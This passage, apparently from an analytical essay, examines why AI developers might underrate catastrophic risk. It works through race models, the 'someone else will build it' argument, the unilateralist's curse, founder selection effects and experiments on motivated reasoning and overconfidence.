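The race is safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own. If such a team cuts safety a little, it only slightly raises its chance of winning, and it lowers its chance of success in every case where it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has much less to lose, because it will rarely win unless it takes risks. When all capabilities are public, most of the danger comes from races in which the top two teams are close.

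Teams in all three versions know how dangerous skimping on safety is, so the extra information concerns only their position in the race. The result is still a problem for the assumption that better-informed developers would be safer. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that real AI research was close to the first row of the table, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers now publish test scores and can try each other's products, so they are presumably closer to the last row, although they can't see what their rivals haven't released.

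The model exaggerates how decisive a small cut in safety can be. When capabilities are public, the team with the higher score always wins, however small the margin. Two exactly equal teams with any enmity would therefore cut their safety to zero. No real company can be sure that skipping one more week of testing would win it the race, and this uncertainty should make reducing safety less attractive.

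### Adding a mistake about safety

Developers may face competition and also misjudge the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of safety effort gives half the protection that teams expect. In the race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader still puts in 0.4 units of safety effort, because it acts on what it believes. It expects a 60% chance of disaster, but its true safety level is 0.2, so the true chance is 80%.

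In this race, the teams could not remove those extra 20 points by learning the truth. If the second team knew that precautions were half as effective, it would halve its estimates of both its own chance of success if it overtook and the leader's chance. The comparison between them would stay the same, so the leader would still put in 0.4 and the chance of disaster would remain 80%.

Better information would help with a different mistake. Suppose the first 0.2 units of safety effort achieve nothing, and each further unit works as expected. A leader who doesn't know this puts in 0.4 units and again has an 80% chance of disaster. If all the teams knew, the leader could raise its effort to 0.6 without the second team overtaking it, and the chance of disaster would fall to 60%. Competition would still prevent the leader from making its system any safer than that.

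A mistake can also cause harm without any competition. A team with no rivals has no reason to skimp on precautions, so it would put maximum effort into them and expect complete safety. If its precautions were half as effective as it thought, it would have a 50% chance of disaster.

### "A disaster would kill the winner too"

A common objection to explanations by competition is that executives cannot profit from winning a race that kills everyone.

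The model already counts the winner's loss, so this doesn't refute it. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) points out that a disaster leaves every firm with a payoff of 0, including the one that caused it. The leader accepts a 60% chance of disaster because, if it took more care, the second team would win with a safety level of 0.2, and the leader's expected payoff would fall from 0.4 to 0.1.

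The objection does cast doubt on the value of e. If a disaster means human extinction, then a team with an enmity of 0.5 thinks a rival's safe success is half as bad as the death of everyone. Few executives would admit to that, and probably few believe it. With a more reasonable enmity of 0.05, a leader who was 0.2 ahead would choose complete safety. But low enmity doesn't protect anyone if the race is close enough. With a lead of only 0.01, the leader would choose a safety level of 0.01/0.05 = 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%. Critics who blame competition therefore don't have to show that the companies hate each other, but the less the companies mind losing, the closer the race has to be for the critics' argument to hold.

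Losing the race may matter more to governments than to companies. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Meta's Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, someone who sincerely believes that slogan has an enmity above 1, a case their model does not cover.

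#### Would a worse disaster deter anyone?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of disaster, however terrible, would not frighten rivals into stopping. Suppose two rivals are ready to deploy an artificial general intelligence, and the chance of disaster is 15% whichever of them does it. The rival that goes first has an 85% chance of winning the prize, while the one that waits has an 85% chance of getting nothing. Both face the same 15% chance of disaster, so making the disaster a thousand times worse would not give either a reason to wait.

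A worse disaster does reduce the project's expected value for both rivals. But because neither waits, it also widens the range of situations in which both are willing to deploy something they expect to do more harm than good. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". He also predicts that smaller disasters along the way would not slow the race. The training pauses that followed the 2026 incidents are some evidence against this, although the companies' rivals had just had incidents too, so pausing may have put them at less of a disadvantage than usual.

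Tan's result depends on the rival going ahead regardless. He contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which two players decide at the outset whether to join a race. Their game starts as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. It stops being one if the harm from a disaster outweighs the advantage of being first, because then neither player wants to race as long as the other holds back. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way, when a player can take the rival's acceleration for granted. That describes some races reasonably well, but applying it to AI assumes that developers can no longer stop together.

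*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race in which players can choose to observe a moratorium. A player that races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while one that observes the moratorium and wins is certain to avoid it. Winning safely is worth 1 and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, so W plays the same role as enmity. In a simplified case with two equally capable players, each has an even chance of winning if both observe the moratorium, which gives an expected payoff of 1 − W/2. A player that broke the moratorium would expect only 0.85, even if breaking it guaranteed victory, so neither would break it if W were below 0.3.

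But in the same simplified case, both players will race if each expects the other to, because a player that paused alone would be sure to lose. Two players with identical and accurate views of the danger could end up in a moratorium or a race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

Competition can also lead companies to race for something that isn't worth having. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, the firms keep racing even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

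### "Someone else will build it"

Developers often defend their work by saying that if they stopped, somebody else would build the same thing. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, presents this as the usual answer to students who learn about the danger and ask "Why are we still building this?" The argument can be sound, but what it justifies depends on whose losses the developer counts.

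Start with a company that counts only its own gains and losses. In the decision model from the first section, it stood to gain 10 or lose 30, and would accept a risk of up to 25%. That assumed that staying out was worth zero. Suppose instead that if the company stays out, a rival will build the system with probability r and with the same risk of disaster, q. Suppose also that the rival's disaster would hurt the company just as much as its own, and that the rival's success would be worth nothing to it. Staying out now has an expected value of −r × q × L, and the company goes ahead if

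q < B / (B + (1 − r)L).

If there is an even chance that the rival will build, the threshold is 40%, as in the first section. At a 90% chance it rises to 77%, and if the rival is certain to build, the company will accept any risk short of certain disaster. This is the cancellation that Tan describes. The company can accept such risks without misjudging the danger or being indifferent to its own destruction, because it expects to face most of that danger whether it builds or not.

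A developer might instead count everybody's gains and losses and be just as happy for a rival to succeed. In the earlier example, society stood to gain 40 or lose 1,000, so a project with a 15% risk was worth −116. If a rival would run the same risk and has probability r of building, staying out is worth −116 × r. Staying out is therefore better unless the rival is certain to build, in which case the two options are equally bad. The argument that someone else will build it can at most make this developer indifferent between building and staying out.

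To have a reason to build, the developer must also believe that it would build more safely than the rival. Suppose its own risk is 15% and the rival's is 20%. The rival's project would then be worth −168 to society, and the developer should build if it is more than 69% sure that the rival would otherwise go ahead. With a smaller safety advantage, it would need to be surer, at about 92% if the rival's risk were 16%.

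Even this assumes that the developer replaces the rival. If both build, and their systems go wrong independently, the chance of at least one disaster is 32%, compared with 20% if the more careful developer stays out. So a company that claims to reduce the danger by competing needs to explain how being ahead will stop the others or make them more careful.

A company can also be right that its rivals won't stop, but only because they believe the same about it. If five companies each continue because the other four will, no single company could stop the race by withdrawing, but all five might be willing to stop together.

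#### Is the other side racing?

The argument requires that the rival is trying to build the same thing. This is easy to establish among companies, because frontier developers can see that several others are building advanced AI. It is less clear between the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues argue that China, at least in public, does not talk or behave as though it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people and organisations associated with the United States have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They add that much of the lobbying based on this story comes from the technology industry, and that the American government has itself loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing.

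China could be working on superintelligence in secret, so its public conduct isn't conclusive. Rendall and colleagues also accept that China may feel compelled to race if the story of a race becomes widely believed. But if they are right that China isn't racing now, a company that justifies its speed by pointing to China is either mistaken about its rival or repeating a convenient claim.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is in no one's self-interest. In their view, racing increases the risk of catastrophe, including nuclear instability, and the winner may not gain decisive power over the losers. They also argue that cooperation or carefully designed deterrence would address the fear of a dominant rival at much lower risk. If they are right, governments that choose to race are misjudging their own interests, and mistaken beliefs as well as incentives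 explain why they race.

Their conclusion is more convincing for governments than for companies, because a government can propose a treaty and threaten consequences for breaking it. A company that would prefer an international agreement still has to decide what to do while none exists.

### An experiment with an artificial race

All these models assume players who calculate well. Another family of models supposes instead that developers copy whoever is doing better. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, summarise the results for a short race in which each developer either always follows safety precautions or never does. If unsafe developers progress 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, unsafe development spreads when its risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, even though the developers would do better as a group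 if they were all safe. Above about 78%, safe development spreads without regulation.

In July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han reported how people behave in a similar game (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*). They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both participants chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. A game lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The participant who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and they shared the prize if they tied.

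Unsafe choices exposed only the winner of the race to a personal setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The risk rose in proportion to the share of the winner's choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The payoffs that Fernández Domingos and Han calculate for participants who always make the same choice show what was at stake.

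| Own choice and rival's choice | Expected earnings, 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but both groups chose it 56% of the time. They also expected choices to depend on people's general attitude to risk, measured by which of six gambles each participant picked, but found no detectable effect. A 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That was significantly more often than either of the other groups in a simple comparison, but the difference was not significant once the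 analysis accounted for what had happened earlier in the game.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Most clearly, people tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In one version of the analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. People who had fallen behind also seemed more inclined to take risks.

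Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these comparisons in advance, so the patterns are better treated as ideas for another experiment than as established findings. The evidence about falling behind is particularly fragile. It applies when both participants had just chosen Safe, and it was statistically significant when the analysis accounted for first-round choices (p = 0.048) but not when it left them out (p = 0.113). After a participant's own Unsafe choice, the relationship tended to go the other way. In the type of analysis they had registered beforehand, the rival's last choice and the participant's position both fell just short of significance.

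The experiment also can't show that competition caused the Unsafe choices. Every participant had a rival and the same incentive to beat them, so there was no comparison group without competition. Unsafe development paid more in each round whatever the rival did, so some people might have chosen it just as often playing alone. The risk of a setback was also private and fell only on winners, so participants could avoid it by losing. The disasters in Armstrong and colleagues' model harm everyone, including those who lose the race.

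These participants may not have judged their risks well. At a maximum risk of 60%, someone who feared an Unsafe rival had a good reason to choose Unsafe too, since it raised their expected earnings from 5 to 27. At 90% the gain was only from 5 to 7, while two participants who trusted each other to stay Safe could expect 59 each. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and found that the stable choice was to open with Unsafe at 60%, but to open with Safe and then copy the rival at 90%. If everyone in the 90% group had followed that strategy, nobody would have chosen Unsafe. In fact, they chose it as often as the 60% group did, which looks more like inattention or poor calculation than a shrewd response to competition.

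The participants were also members of the public playing for a few pounds, and they saw the exact risk on their screens in every round. Frontier developers have to estimate the risk themselves, so an experiment that supplies the correct figure can't show whether their estimates are right. A more useful follow-up would have some participants play without a rival and others estimate the risk from incomplete evidence before they choose.

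## Are the people who choose to build AI the ones who underestimate its risk?

Developers can build something harmful even if they want only the common good and their judgement is no worse than anyone else's. This can happen when many people assess a project separately and only those who think well of it go ahead. The builders are then too optimistic as a group because of who chose to build, rather than because building changed them, which is called a selection effect. If this explains AI development, critics could be right that developers underrate the danger but wrong to look for the cause in their characters.

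### The unilateralist's curse

In 1859 Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not, and their restraint made no difference once Austin did. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several actors can go ahead alone, the most optimistic one determines whether the project happens, so harmful projects go ahead too often.

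In the model, each actor wants to go ahead only if the project's true value to everyone is positive. Nobody knows that value, so each actor relies on an estimate, which equals the true value plus a random error. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

Suppose the true value is −1 and each error comes from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. An actor will wrongly think the project worthwhile only if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability of about 16%. Each actor therefore holds back with a probability of about 0.84, and the chance that at least one of N actors goes ahead is

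1 − 0.84^N.

The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 16% with one actor, 58% with five and 82% with ten. The estimates of those who go ahead average about +0.5, which is 1.5 too high, even though nobody in the model is biased or selfish and the average estimate across all the actors is still −1, the true value.

Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. If bidders estimate an item's value independently, the highest bidder has probably overestimated it and will pay too much, even if the bidders are right on average.

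More accurate estimates help a great deal. If the standard deviation of the errors were 0.5 instead of 1, the chance that at least one of five actors goes ahead would fall from 58% to about 11%. But trying to correct individual bias would not help here, because none of the actors is biased.

In the model of the curse, builders are more optimistic than abstainers whether or not AI is worth building. Their average estimate is about 1.8 higher when the true value is −1, and the gap is exactly the same when the true value is +1 and they are right to go ahead. We should therefore expect a survey to find AI developers more optimistic than other experts whichever group is right, so such a finding would not be evidence that AI is too dangerous to build.

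### How well the model fits AI companies

The model assumes that the actors share an aim, that their errors are independent, that the project has the same value whoever carries it out, and that one actor is enough to carry it out. None of these assumptions holds exactly for AI companies, but not all of these differences weaken the curse.

The owners and staff of AI companies can become very rich, so these companies do not aim only at the common good. Suppose going ahead brings an actor a private gain of 0.5 on top of the project's value to everyone. The actor will now go ahead if it estimates that value to be above −0.5. Nearly half of those who go ahead would believe that the project does more harm than good. Private gain and honest error would both lead actors to go ahead, and an outsider could find examples of each.

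The errors are not independent either. Researchers at different companies read the same papers, and people like Coxon move between companies. If everyone made exactly the same error, ten actors would be no more dangerous than one. The table shows the case where any two actors' errors have a correlation of 0.5, halfway between independence and identical errors.

| Number of actors | Basic model | Correlated errors | Private gain of 0.5 |
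|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 31% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 98% |

Correlation between actors' errors weakens the unilateralist's curse, but ten actors are still more than three times as likely as one to produce a harmful project. It also makes companies more likely to err together, so that several go ahead at once and each takes the others' confidence as support for its own.

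The assumption that one actor is enough is reasonable for a superintelligence that nobody can control, because a single one could harm everyone. But Austin could release rabbits on his own, and nobody can build a superintelligence that way. A frontier developer needs chips, investors and hundreds of skilled staff, and enough pessimists among the investors and staff could stop it. On the other hand, the relevant number of actors is larger than the handful of companies that exist today, because it includes everyone who could have founded such a company and decided not to.

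AI companies most often dispute the remaining assumption, that it doesn't matter who carries out the project. Several have justified building AI by saying they would do it more safely than others.

### How to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should reduce their willingness to do so just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. They suggest three ways to do this.

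The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This may not be enough, because people can still disagree after a full discussion, and the information is sometimes dangerous to share.

An actor can also discount its own estimate without talking to anybody. It should ask what the project is probably worth if everybody else has considered it and decided against it, because its own decision makes a difference only in that case. Sensible bidders do much the same when they bid below their own valuation. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when projects are worth zero on average and their values vary as much as the errors in the estimates. Each actor should go ahead only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. In the worked example, this rule would cut the chance that one of four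 actors launches the harmful project from about 50% to 9%, while a project worth +1 would still go ahead 94% of the time.

An actor who knows about the unilateralist's curse but doesn't adjust its own estimate to account for others' restraint is overconfident in a mild sense. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that few people could do the exact calculation, but a founder could at least ask why equally capable people have declined to build the same thing.

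Finally, actors can keep their opinions but let somebody else decide, for example by following existing laws or holding a majority vote. If five actors voted in the worked example, the harmful project would win a majority only about 3% of the time. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the chance of the project going ahead from 58% to 16%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a group of American microbiologists who agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

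Choosing who votes is a serious problem for AI, because people who judged a project harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out. A vote among only those with the means therefore favours optimists. In the worked example, suppose 100 people consider founding an AI company and the 16 with positive estimates each found one. If all 100 voted, they would reject the project by 84 to 16, but the 16 founders voting alone would approve it unanimously. An agreement among AI companies may therefore be much less cautious than one that includes people who chose not to build.

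Bostrom and colleagues accept that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this to argue that acting alone has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the unilateralist’s curse brought them closer to the right amount of it.

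The historical argument is a good reason not to require general agreement before every invention. It is weaker for a project that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to record a failure. Giving everyone a veto would create the opposite problem, since the most pessimistic actor could block a good project. An agreement to pause AI development that needs every developer to join has the same weakness, because the developer who sees the least value in the pause can spoil it.

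### An experiment on betting on one's own skill

The curse can arise from random errors alone, but people who choose to enter a competition may also overrate themselves. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tested this with an artificial market. In each round, participants who had been given $10 decided whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight successful entrants. The successful entrants shared $50, with higher-ranked entrants receiving more, and every other entrant lost $10. If more than five entrants were unsuccessful, the entrants as a group lost money.

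Chance determined the ranking in some rounds. In others, the ranking depended on how well participants did at puzzles or a quiz about sport and current events, and they did not learn their ranks until the end. The same people played both kinds of round, so a general taste for gambling could not explain a difference between the two kinds.

More people entered when the ranking depended on skill, and profits were lower. Participants also forecast how many others would enter, so Camerer and Lovallo could check whether people had underestimated the number of entrants. The researchers concluded that the main cause of the extra entry was overconfidence about relative skill.

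The effect was largest among people who had volunteered after learning that skill would affect their earnings. They apparently overlooked that their competitors had volunteered for the same reason. Someone who is better than most people at a quiz may be only average among people who sign up for one. Similarly, a founder who worries about safety more than most technology executives do may not be more careful than others who found AI companies because they are worried about safety.

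Later results make this evidence much weaker. Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, point out that six of the eight original sessions included only men. They repeated the experiment with 59 men and 59 women and found only very weak evidence that skill-based ranking lowered profits. Volunteers who knew that skill would count entered less often, not more, because the women among them did worse on the quiz than the men and sensibly stayed out more.

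In a second experiment, Danková and Servátka used addition problems and found no effect of either skill-based ranking or self-selection. Men and women entered at similar rates, so the presence of women alone does not explain why the effect disappeared. The task probably matters too. In market-entry games, researchers including Moore and Cain have found excess entry when the task is easy and less entry when it is hard, as the quiz research in the first section would predict. By the same pattern, founders who see aligning a superintelligence as hard should be less inclined to try it. Overconfidence might still lead people to enter if they think of their job as the more familiar work of writing software or running a company.

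Another explanation doesn't require people to overrate themselves. Heath and Tversky proposed that people like to bet on uncertain things when they feel competent in the subject. An AI researcher might similarly prefer a risk she can work on to one she can only watch, even if she judges her chances accurately.

### Chief executives who make acquisitions

Evidence from real companies avoids some of the problems of quizzes and small stakes. In *Who Makes Acquisitions?*, Malmendier and Tate (2007) studied the heads of 394 large American companies between 1980 and 1994 to find out whether overconfident executives buy more companies. They needed a measure of overconfidence that did not depend on how the purchases turned out.

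Malmendier and Tate measured overconfidence using executives' stock options, which gave them the right to buy their own company's shares at a fixed price, usually for ten years. A chief executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a cautious one should generally use the options early, sell the shares and invest the money elsewhere. Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they had ever kept an option into its final year when the shares were worth at least 40% more than the fixed price, such as $140 or more for an option to buy at $100.

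The overconfident executives made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 company-years, or 16%, compared with 343 of 3,249, or 11%, for the others. Their odds of making an acquisition were about 65% higher. Investors also reacted worse to their bids. The buyer's shares fell by an average of 0.90% over the three days around an announcement, compared with 0.12% for the others.

Measuring how long executives hold their options helps to distinguish overconfidence from greed. An executive who knowingly makes bad acquisitions to run a bigger company has a reason to get his own money out. Those who held their options too long left their own money exposed to their acquisitions, which suggests that they believed the deals were good. Inside knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because they would typically have made more by selling early and spreading their investments.

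For example, Keith Crane, who ran Colgate-Palmolive for the first four years covered by the data, never held an option to expiration and bought no companies. His successor, Reuben Mark, held some to expiration and made four acquisitions in eleven years. One pair of executives is weak evidence, but when Malmendier and Tate compared executives only with others at the same company, those who held options to expiration were still more likely to make acquisitions.

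The measure is imperfect. *What Is CEO Overconfidence?* (Kaplan, Sorensen and Zakolyukina, 2020) lists other reasons for keeping options, such as delaying tax or obeying a board rule. It also compares the measure with assessments of 67 people, based on long interviews that typically took place before they became chief executives. Those who later held their options too long had scored lower on analytical skill, listening and openness to criticism, which is consistent with overconfidence and even resembles hubris. But only nine of the 67 were in this group. In *Behavioral CEOs* (Malmendier and Tate, 2015), the measure classes about 20% of executives as overconfident in the early data and 40% in later data, possibly because companies began to award more options. Malmendier and Tate also warn that a correlation between overconfidence and company decisions doesn't prove that one causes the other.

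Even if the measure is accurate, most of the executives who made acquisitions were not overconfident. The overconfident group accounted for 24% of company-years with an acquisition, compared with 17% of all company-years. Overconfident people could likewise be more common among those who build AI than elsewhere but still be a minority. A few overconfident founders might be enough to start a race that better-calibrated people then join.

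The same test could not show what AI executives believe about extinction. Shares and cash are equally worthless if everyone dies, so someone choosing between them needs to consider only the futures in which people survive. An executive who puts the risk of extinction at 50% could sensibly keep every share. Keeping them might be evidence of confidence in the company's profits, but not of confidence that it can control what it builds.

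### Founders who warned about the danger

The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit the theory that the people who build AI are those with the lowest p(doom) well. If that were true, founders of AI companies should sound less worried than other researchers. But Sam Altman made his remark about the end of the world before he co-founded OpenAI, and Elon Musk helped found it partly because he feared what Google's leaders might do with powerful AI. Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, gives an estimate of the danger well above the median in AI Impacts' latest survey of researchers. Yann LeCun, who puts the risk at effectively zero, does fit the theory, though he did not found Meta.

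Founders with a high p(doom) may still be unusually optimistic about control. People who think superintelligence is a fairy tale, as Cal Newport does, have no reason to found a company to build it. Suppose half of all researchers think there is a 2% chance that somebody will build superintelligence, half think there is an 80% chance, and all of them put the chance of disaster at 15% if somebody does. Their overall estimates of disaster are 0.3% and 12%, averaging about 6%. A founder who shared the 80% estimate but thought control was easier, and so put the chance of disaster at only 10%, would have an overall estimate of 8%. That is higher than the researchers' average, even though he is more confident than any of them that the technology can be controlled.

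Founders may also differ from other people in how much good they expect their own company to do, and may think they are reducing the risk of disaster when they are increasing it. Suppose ten groups of researchers agree that the overall risk is 25%, and each will found a safer company if it expects that to lower the risk. Any new company would in fact add three percentage points by making the race faster. If the groups' estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of three points, the calculation is the same as in the worked example, with different units. There is an 82% chance that at least one group founds a company, and on average the founders will believe they are reducing the risk by about 1.6 points.

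The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar decision. In 1939 he realised that uranium could produce an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and told colleagues, which led to the British bomb project. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he later left the American project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb. If he made a mistake, it was about Germany and the United States rather than the power of the weapon.

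This version of the selection argument fits the founders of AI companies better than the version about p(doom), but it is harder to test. Almost anyone who founds a company for the public good must believe that it will do some good, so a critic needs to show that the founders overestimated how much. One possible sign is that people who distrusted Google helped to found OpenAI, and people who left OpenAI then founded Anthropic. Each new company may have been more careful than the last, but each also added a competitor. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra teams make a disaster more likely.

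The model does not settle the question, because a careful newcomer can also develop safety methods that its rivals copy. Nobody knows how quickly or safely Google would have proceeded if OpenAI and Anthropic had never existed, so the founders' belief that they would help has been neither proven nor refuted.

### Who joins and who leaves

Selection continues after a company is founded, because people choose whether to join and whether to stay. If other employees are like Neel Nanda and would stay only while they thought their work reduced the risk, nearly all of a company's staff will say in a poll that it does, because those who stopped believing it will have left.

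Resignations can also lower a company's average estimate of the danger without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 90 employees put the risk at 10% and ten put it at 50%, for an average of 14%. If the ten resign in protest, the average falls to 10%. Coxon's departure from Anthropic may have had a tiny effect of this kind, although he had hoped to change how others saw the danger.

Recruitment can also favor people who are worried about AI, because a company that warns about catastrophe will attract people who want to prevent it, especially to its safety teams. That may be one reason so many of the employees who have spoken publicly give high estimates of the risk. Field's survey included too few people from industry to settle which effect is stronger, so it is still unclear whether frontier developers' staff are more or less worried than other people with the same skills.

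A company could find out by asking job applicants to estimate the risk before it makes any offers, then asking them again every year. It would need to keep asking those who turned the job down or later left. If the applicants who joined were already more optimistic than the rest, that would point to selection. If they started with similar views and became more optimistic only after joining, the cause would more likely be the work, the pay or their colleagues.

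## Can incentives and routine change what developers believe?

People who join an AI company with a realistic view of the danger may later underrate it. Their pay and reputation give them a motive to believe the work is safe, and they can get used to warnings when no disaster follows. If both processes are common, some developers may be sincerely mistaken about the risk, partly because they are rewarded for taking it.

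### Motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Kunda argued that both kinds of goal influence which memories, beliefs and rules of inference come to mind. A student who wants to believe she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures and still feel that she has looked at the evidence fairly.

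However, Kunda argues that people can believe what they want only if they find a justification they think would persuade a neutral observer, and that strong evidence often makes them accept conclusions they dislike. Motives should therefore influence beliefs most where evidence is thin. A developer will soon learn whether its next model is as good as it wanted to believe, but it has no test results to contradict a wishful belief that it could control a superintelligence.

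Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, apply Kunda's idea to AI developers. They list profit and national security among the causes of the race to build powerful AI, and add that developers' own interests may blind them to the risks. Those interests may include money, power, or the wish to "see oneself as being and doing good". The last motive could affect even someone who owns no shares. An employee who joined a company to make AI safer would find it painful to conclude that she had made it more dangerous.

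Bengio and colleagues say only that motivated reasoning "may also be at play", and they give no data on developers' beliefs. One could easily accuse almost anyone in the debate of the same thing. Bengio and colleagues also have a conclusion they would like to be true, since their paper proposes a different kind of AI that explains the world without pursuing goals.

Kunda also discusses an older objection, raised by critics in the 1970s, that people might reach flattering conclusions because of what they already believe rather than what they want. An engineer who has solved every previous problem may expect to solve the next one even if nobody pays her to think so. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to give the motive to some people at random and see whether their beliefs change.

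### Experiments in which the incentive came first

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, gave 288 people an intelligence test. They told half the participants that they could later earn €15 by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before those meetings, everyone privately estimated their probability of having come in the top two of a group of four. The researchers paid them in a way that made an honest estimate the most profitable.

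Participants who expected to persuade others put their chance of being in the top two of their group at 62.0% on average, compared with 57.8% for the rest. Since only half of each group can be in the top two, even those who didn't expect to persuade anyone were overconfident by about eight points. The prospect of money added about four more.

This difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it is no longer significant without one participant who put their chance at 5%. But Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated the experiment with 400 people and found a larger difference, 60.8% versus 54.4%.

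They also tested whether the extra confidence was useful. Before the meetings, they gave the persuaders feedback that was wrong a quarter of the time, so luck made some people more confident than others who had done equally well. Each extra percentage point of confidence raised the listeners' estimate of a persuader's chances by about 0.32 points. When the listeners had taken a short course in spotting lies, confidence no longer had a clear benefit. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in a separate experiment. People who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance and, when they could look for information about how they had done, searched in ways likely to bring good news.

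Founders who ask investors for billions are in a somewhat similar position, since they have to persuade people who can't easily check their claims. But they are mostly selling the value of their product, so the experiments give more reason to expect overconfidence about capability than about safety. Overconfidence about safety should grow mainly when someone has to argue that a system is safe, for example to a regulator or a worried recruit.

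Debating competitions are closer to that situation. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) studied 473 debaters at four international competitions, which randomly assigned them to argue for or against a motion and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debaters spoke, the researchers offered them money for accurate answers to questions about relevant facts. In a debate about free movement in the European Union, for instance, they estimated the probability that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll thought the Schengen Area did their country more harm than good.

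Debaters assigned to argue for a motion rated facts that favoured it as 7.2 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did (about 0.26 standard deviations). They were also 5.9 points more confident that their side would win most of the debates in other rooms, where their own skill could not affect the result. The assignment did not significantly change how they divided a donation between charities before the debate, so the evidence that it changed their values is weaker.

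Listening to the other side for an hour did little to close the gaps. Offering a prize of €50 instead of €5 for accuracy also had no clear effect. More experienced debaters shifted less on the facts but were just as biased about which side had the better case. Part of the reason for the bias was that debaters worked harder to find arguments for their own side and did not allow for this when judging the question. An AI company could make the same mistake if its staff spent months preparing the case for releasing a model and a few days on the case against, even if nobody suppressed anything.

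The gaps were only about a fifth as large as the average effect in earlier laboratory studies. On the other hand, debaters argue for a side for little more than an hour and gain nothing if the motion is true, whereas AI employees may defend their company for years and own part of it. It is unclear how much more that would change their beliefs. Schwardmann and colleagues mention several studies with material rewards:

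- Chen and Gesche (2017) found that advisers who earned a commission for recommending an investment were 17 percentage points more likely to choose it for themselves. The experiment had only 99 participants.
- Di Tella and colleagues (2007) found that squatters who received legal ownership of their land, in a process close to random, came to hold more favourable views of markets. Shares in an AI company might have a similar effect, although the squatters may also have learned something from being owners.
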